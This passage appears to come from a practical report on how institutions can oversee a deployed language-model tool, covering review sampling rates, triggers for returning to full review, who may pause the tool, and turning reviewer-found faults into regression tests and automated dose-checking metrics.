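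Allowing one error in 950 reviews would leave the worse tool's chance of passing at 5 percent and raise the better tool's from 74 to 92 percent, but it would take 48 days instead of 30. This rule suits errors that cause inconvenience or extra work. After a serious error, the institution should find the cause and start the count again.

### What brings back full review

Three events should return the tool to the full stage, whatever its record:

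- **A model update.** The earlier reviews covered a different model. The same applies to a major change in the prompt or in the data the tool can search.
- **A new use.** Full review can apply to the new use alone, for instance by giving it half of the 30 daily reviews for the first month.
- **A serious error.** One is enough, whether a reviewer, a user or a patient finds it.

If the vendor updated its model every six weeks, the tool would never leave the full stage, because 600 random reviews take that long. The institution could ask the vendor to keep one version available for longer. It could also run 50 stored inputs through the old and new versions and compare the 100 outputs, which would take about seven hours to read. A good result would justify a shorter full stage after a minor update, though the institution would have to judge how much shorter.

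The evidence for these rules varies:

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Start with more manual review | Kellogg and colleagues predict the need for it, but nobody has compared schedules |
| Read less after a long clean run | Established in industry but untested for language models; 600 reviews follow from the detection formula, and the 1-in-200 target is illustrative |
| Return after one serious error | Adapted from the rule for ending reduced inspection; untested for language models |
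| Return after an update or new use | Reasoning: earlier reviews did not cover the new conditions |
| Always keep some random reviews | Measured: in EviSearch, about 60 percent of errors were outside the review queue |
| Don't shorten each review | Indirect: in one pathology experiment, time pressure made errors larger; four minutes is illustrative |

An institution can use its own records to improve the illustrative numbers. If reviewers find no serious errors in the full stage but users report several, the reviews are missing errors, and the institution should extend that stage.

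### Who may pause the system

Under the standard, the "responsible authority" that manages the inspection can be the producer, the buyer or an independent body. A vendor has a commercial reason to keep its tool running, so an institution that uses the tool should keep the power to pause it.

The standard's own stopping rule would be too slow. With one lot a day, inspectors would have to reject at least two lots to reach tightened inspection and five more to stop. That takes at least seven days, during which the tool would produce 7,000 outputs.

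For example, an alternative rule could let any reviewer who finds a serious error suspend the affected use until the next working day. A named senior clinician, or the equivalent outside medicine, could pause the whole tool without waiting for a committee. That person and the technical lead would then have to agree on the cause and the repair before restarting it. Kellogg and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance who is accountable for finding the cause, since detecting a decline does not fix it.

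A pause is practical only if staff can do the work themselves. If the tool saves three minutes per output, pausing it adds 50 hours of work a day. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff may lose skills they no longer use, which would make it harder to take a failing model offline. They suggest that professionals regularly practice high-impact tasks without AI. The institution should decide beforehand which tasks can wait.

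### Turning a fault into a regression test

When reviewers find a fault, staff can build a regression test from it, as Duke did for Scout. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, proposes a procedure for this as part of PSA-Eval, a method that tracks individual failures as well as scores. It has four steps:

1. **Mark.** Staff record the failure with its input, score and reviewer's notes, along with the versions of the model and prompt.
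2. **Patch.** They make the smallest repair that could work, such as changing one line of the prompt, and link it to the failure.
3. **Regress.** They test the repaired system on the original input, on similar inputs and on versions in other languages.
4. **Close.** They close the case after at least three test batches in a row in which the failure doesn't return and the repair causes no new ones.

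Meng tried the evaluation method on a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. The receptionist answered 27 questions in each of three languages, Mandarin, Cantonese and English, for 81 answers. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but the judge model labeled answers with scores of 15, 17 and 19 "excellent". Scores for one question differed by nine points between languages, but the judge gave every answer full marks for consistency across languages because it received only one answer at a time.

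The pilot shows why people need to examine the individual results behind an average, but it did not test the four-step procedure. Meng describes the three batches as a practical compromise between cost and confidence. Three may be too few, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If a repair only reduces a fault to 10 percent of runs, three batches that each run the input once will all pass 73 percent of the time. Running the input ten times in each batch would reduce that to 4 percent.

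Staff could apply these steps to the misread doses at Duke. After marking the faulty summary and patching the prompt, they would test the new prompt on the original note, on notes with half tablets, doses that change, or two doses a day, and on other tasks that mention medication. They would close the case only if the prompt passed every test repeatedly.

### From a regression test to a metric

A regression test covers only its stored inputs. To measure how often the fault occurs in everyday use, staff need a rule that works on new outputs. For the dose error, a program could check each drug and dose in a summary against the patient's record. The metric would be the share of summaries with at least one unmatched dose.

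The program would also make mistakes. It might flag "0.5 g" because the record has "500 mg", or pass an old dose that the patient no longer takes. Staff should therefore compare its results with reviewers' judgments on a random sample of summaries and on a separate set of summaries with difficult doses. The random sample shows how often the program raises false alarms in normal use, and the difficult set provides enough real errors to estimate how many it misses.

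If the program does well, it can check the doses in all 1,000 daily outputs, and reviewers can spend less of their four minutes on doses and more on other faults. They should still check some doses by hand, particularly after an update, in case the model starts making a kind of dose error that the program can't detect. Other faults, such as leaving out the most important diagnosis, are harder to express as a rule. Staff may need a separately validated judge model for these or have to keep checking them by hand.
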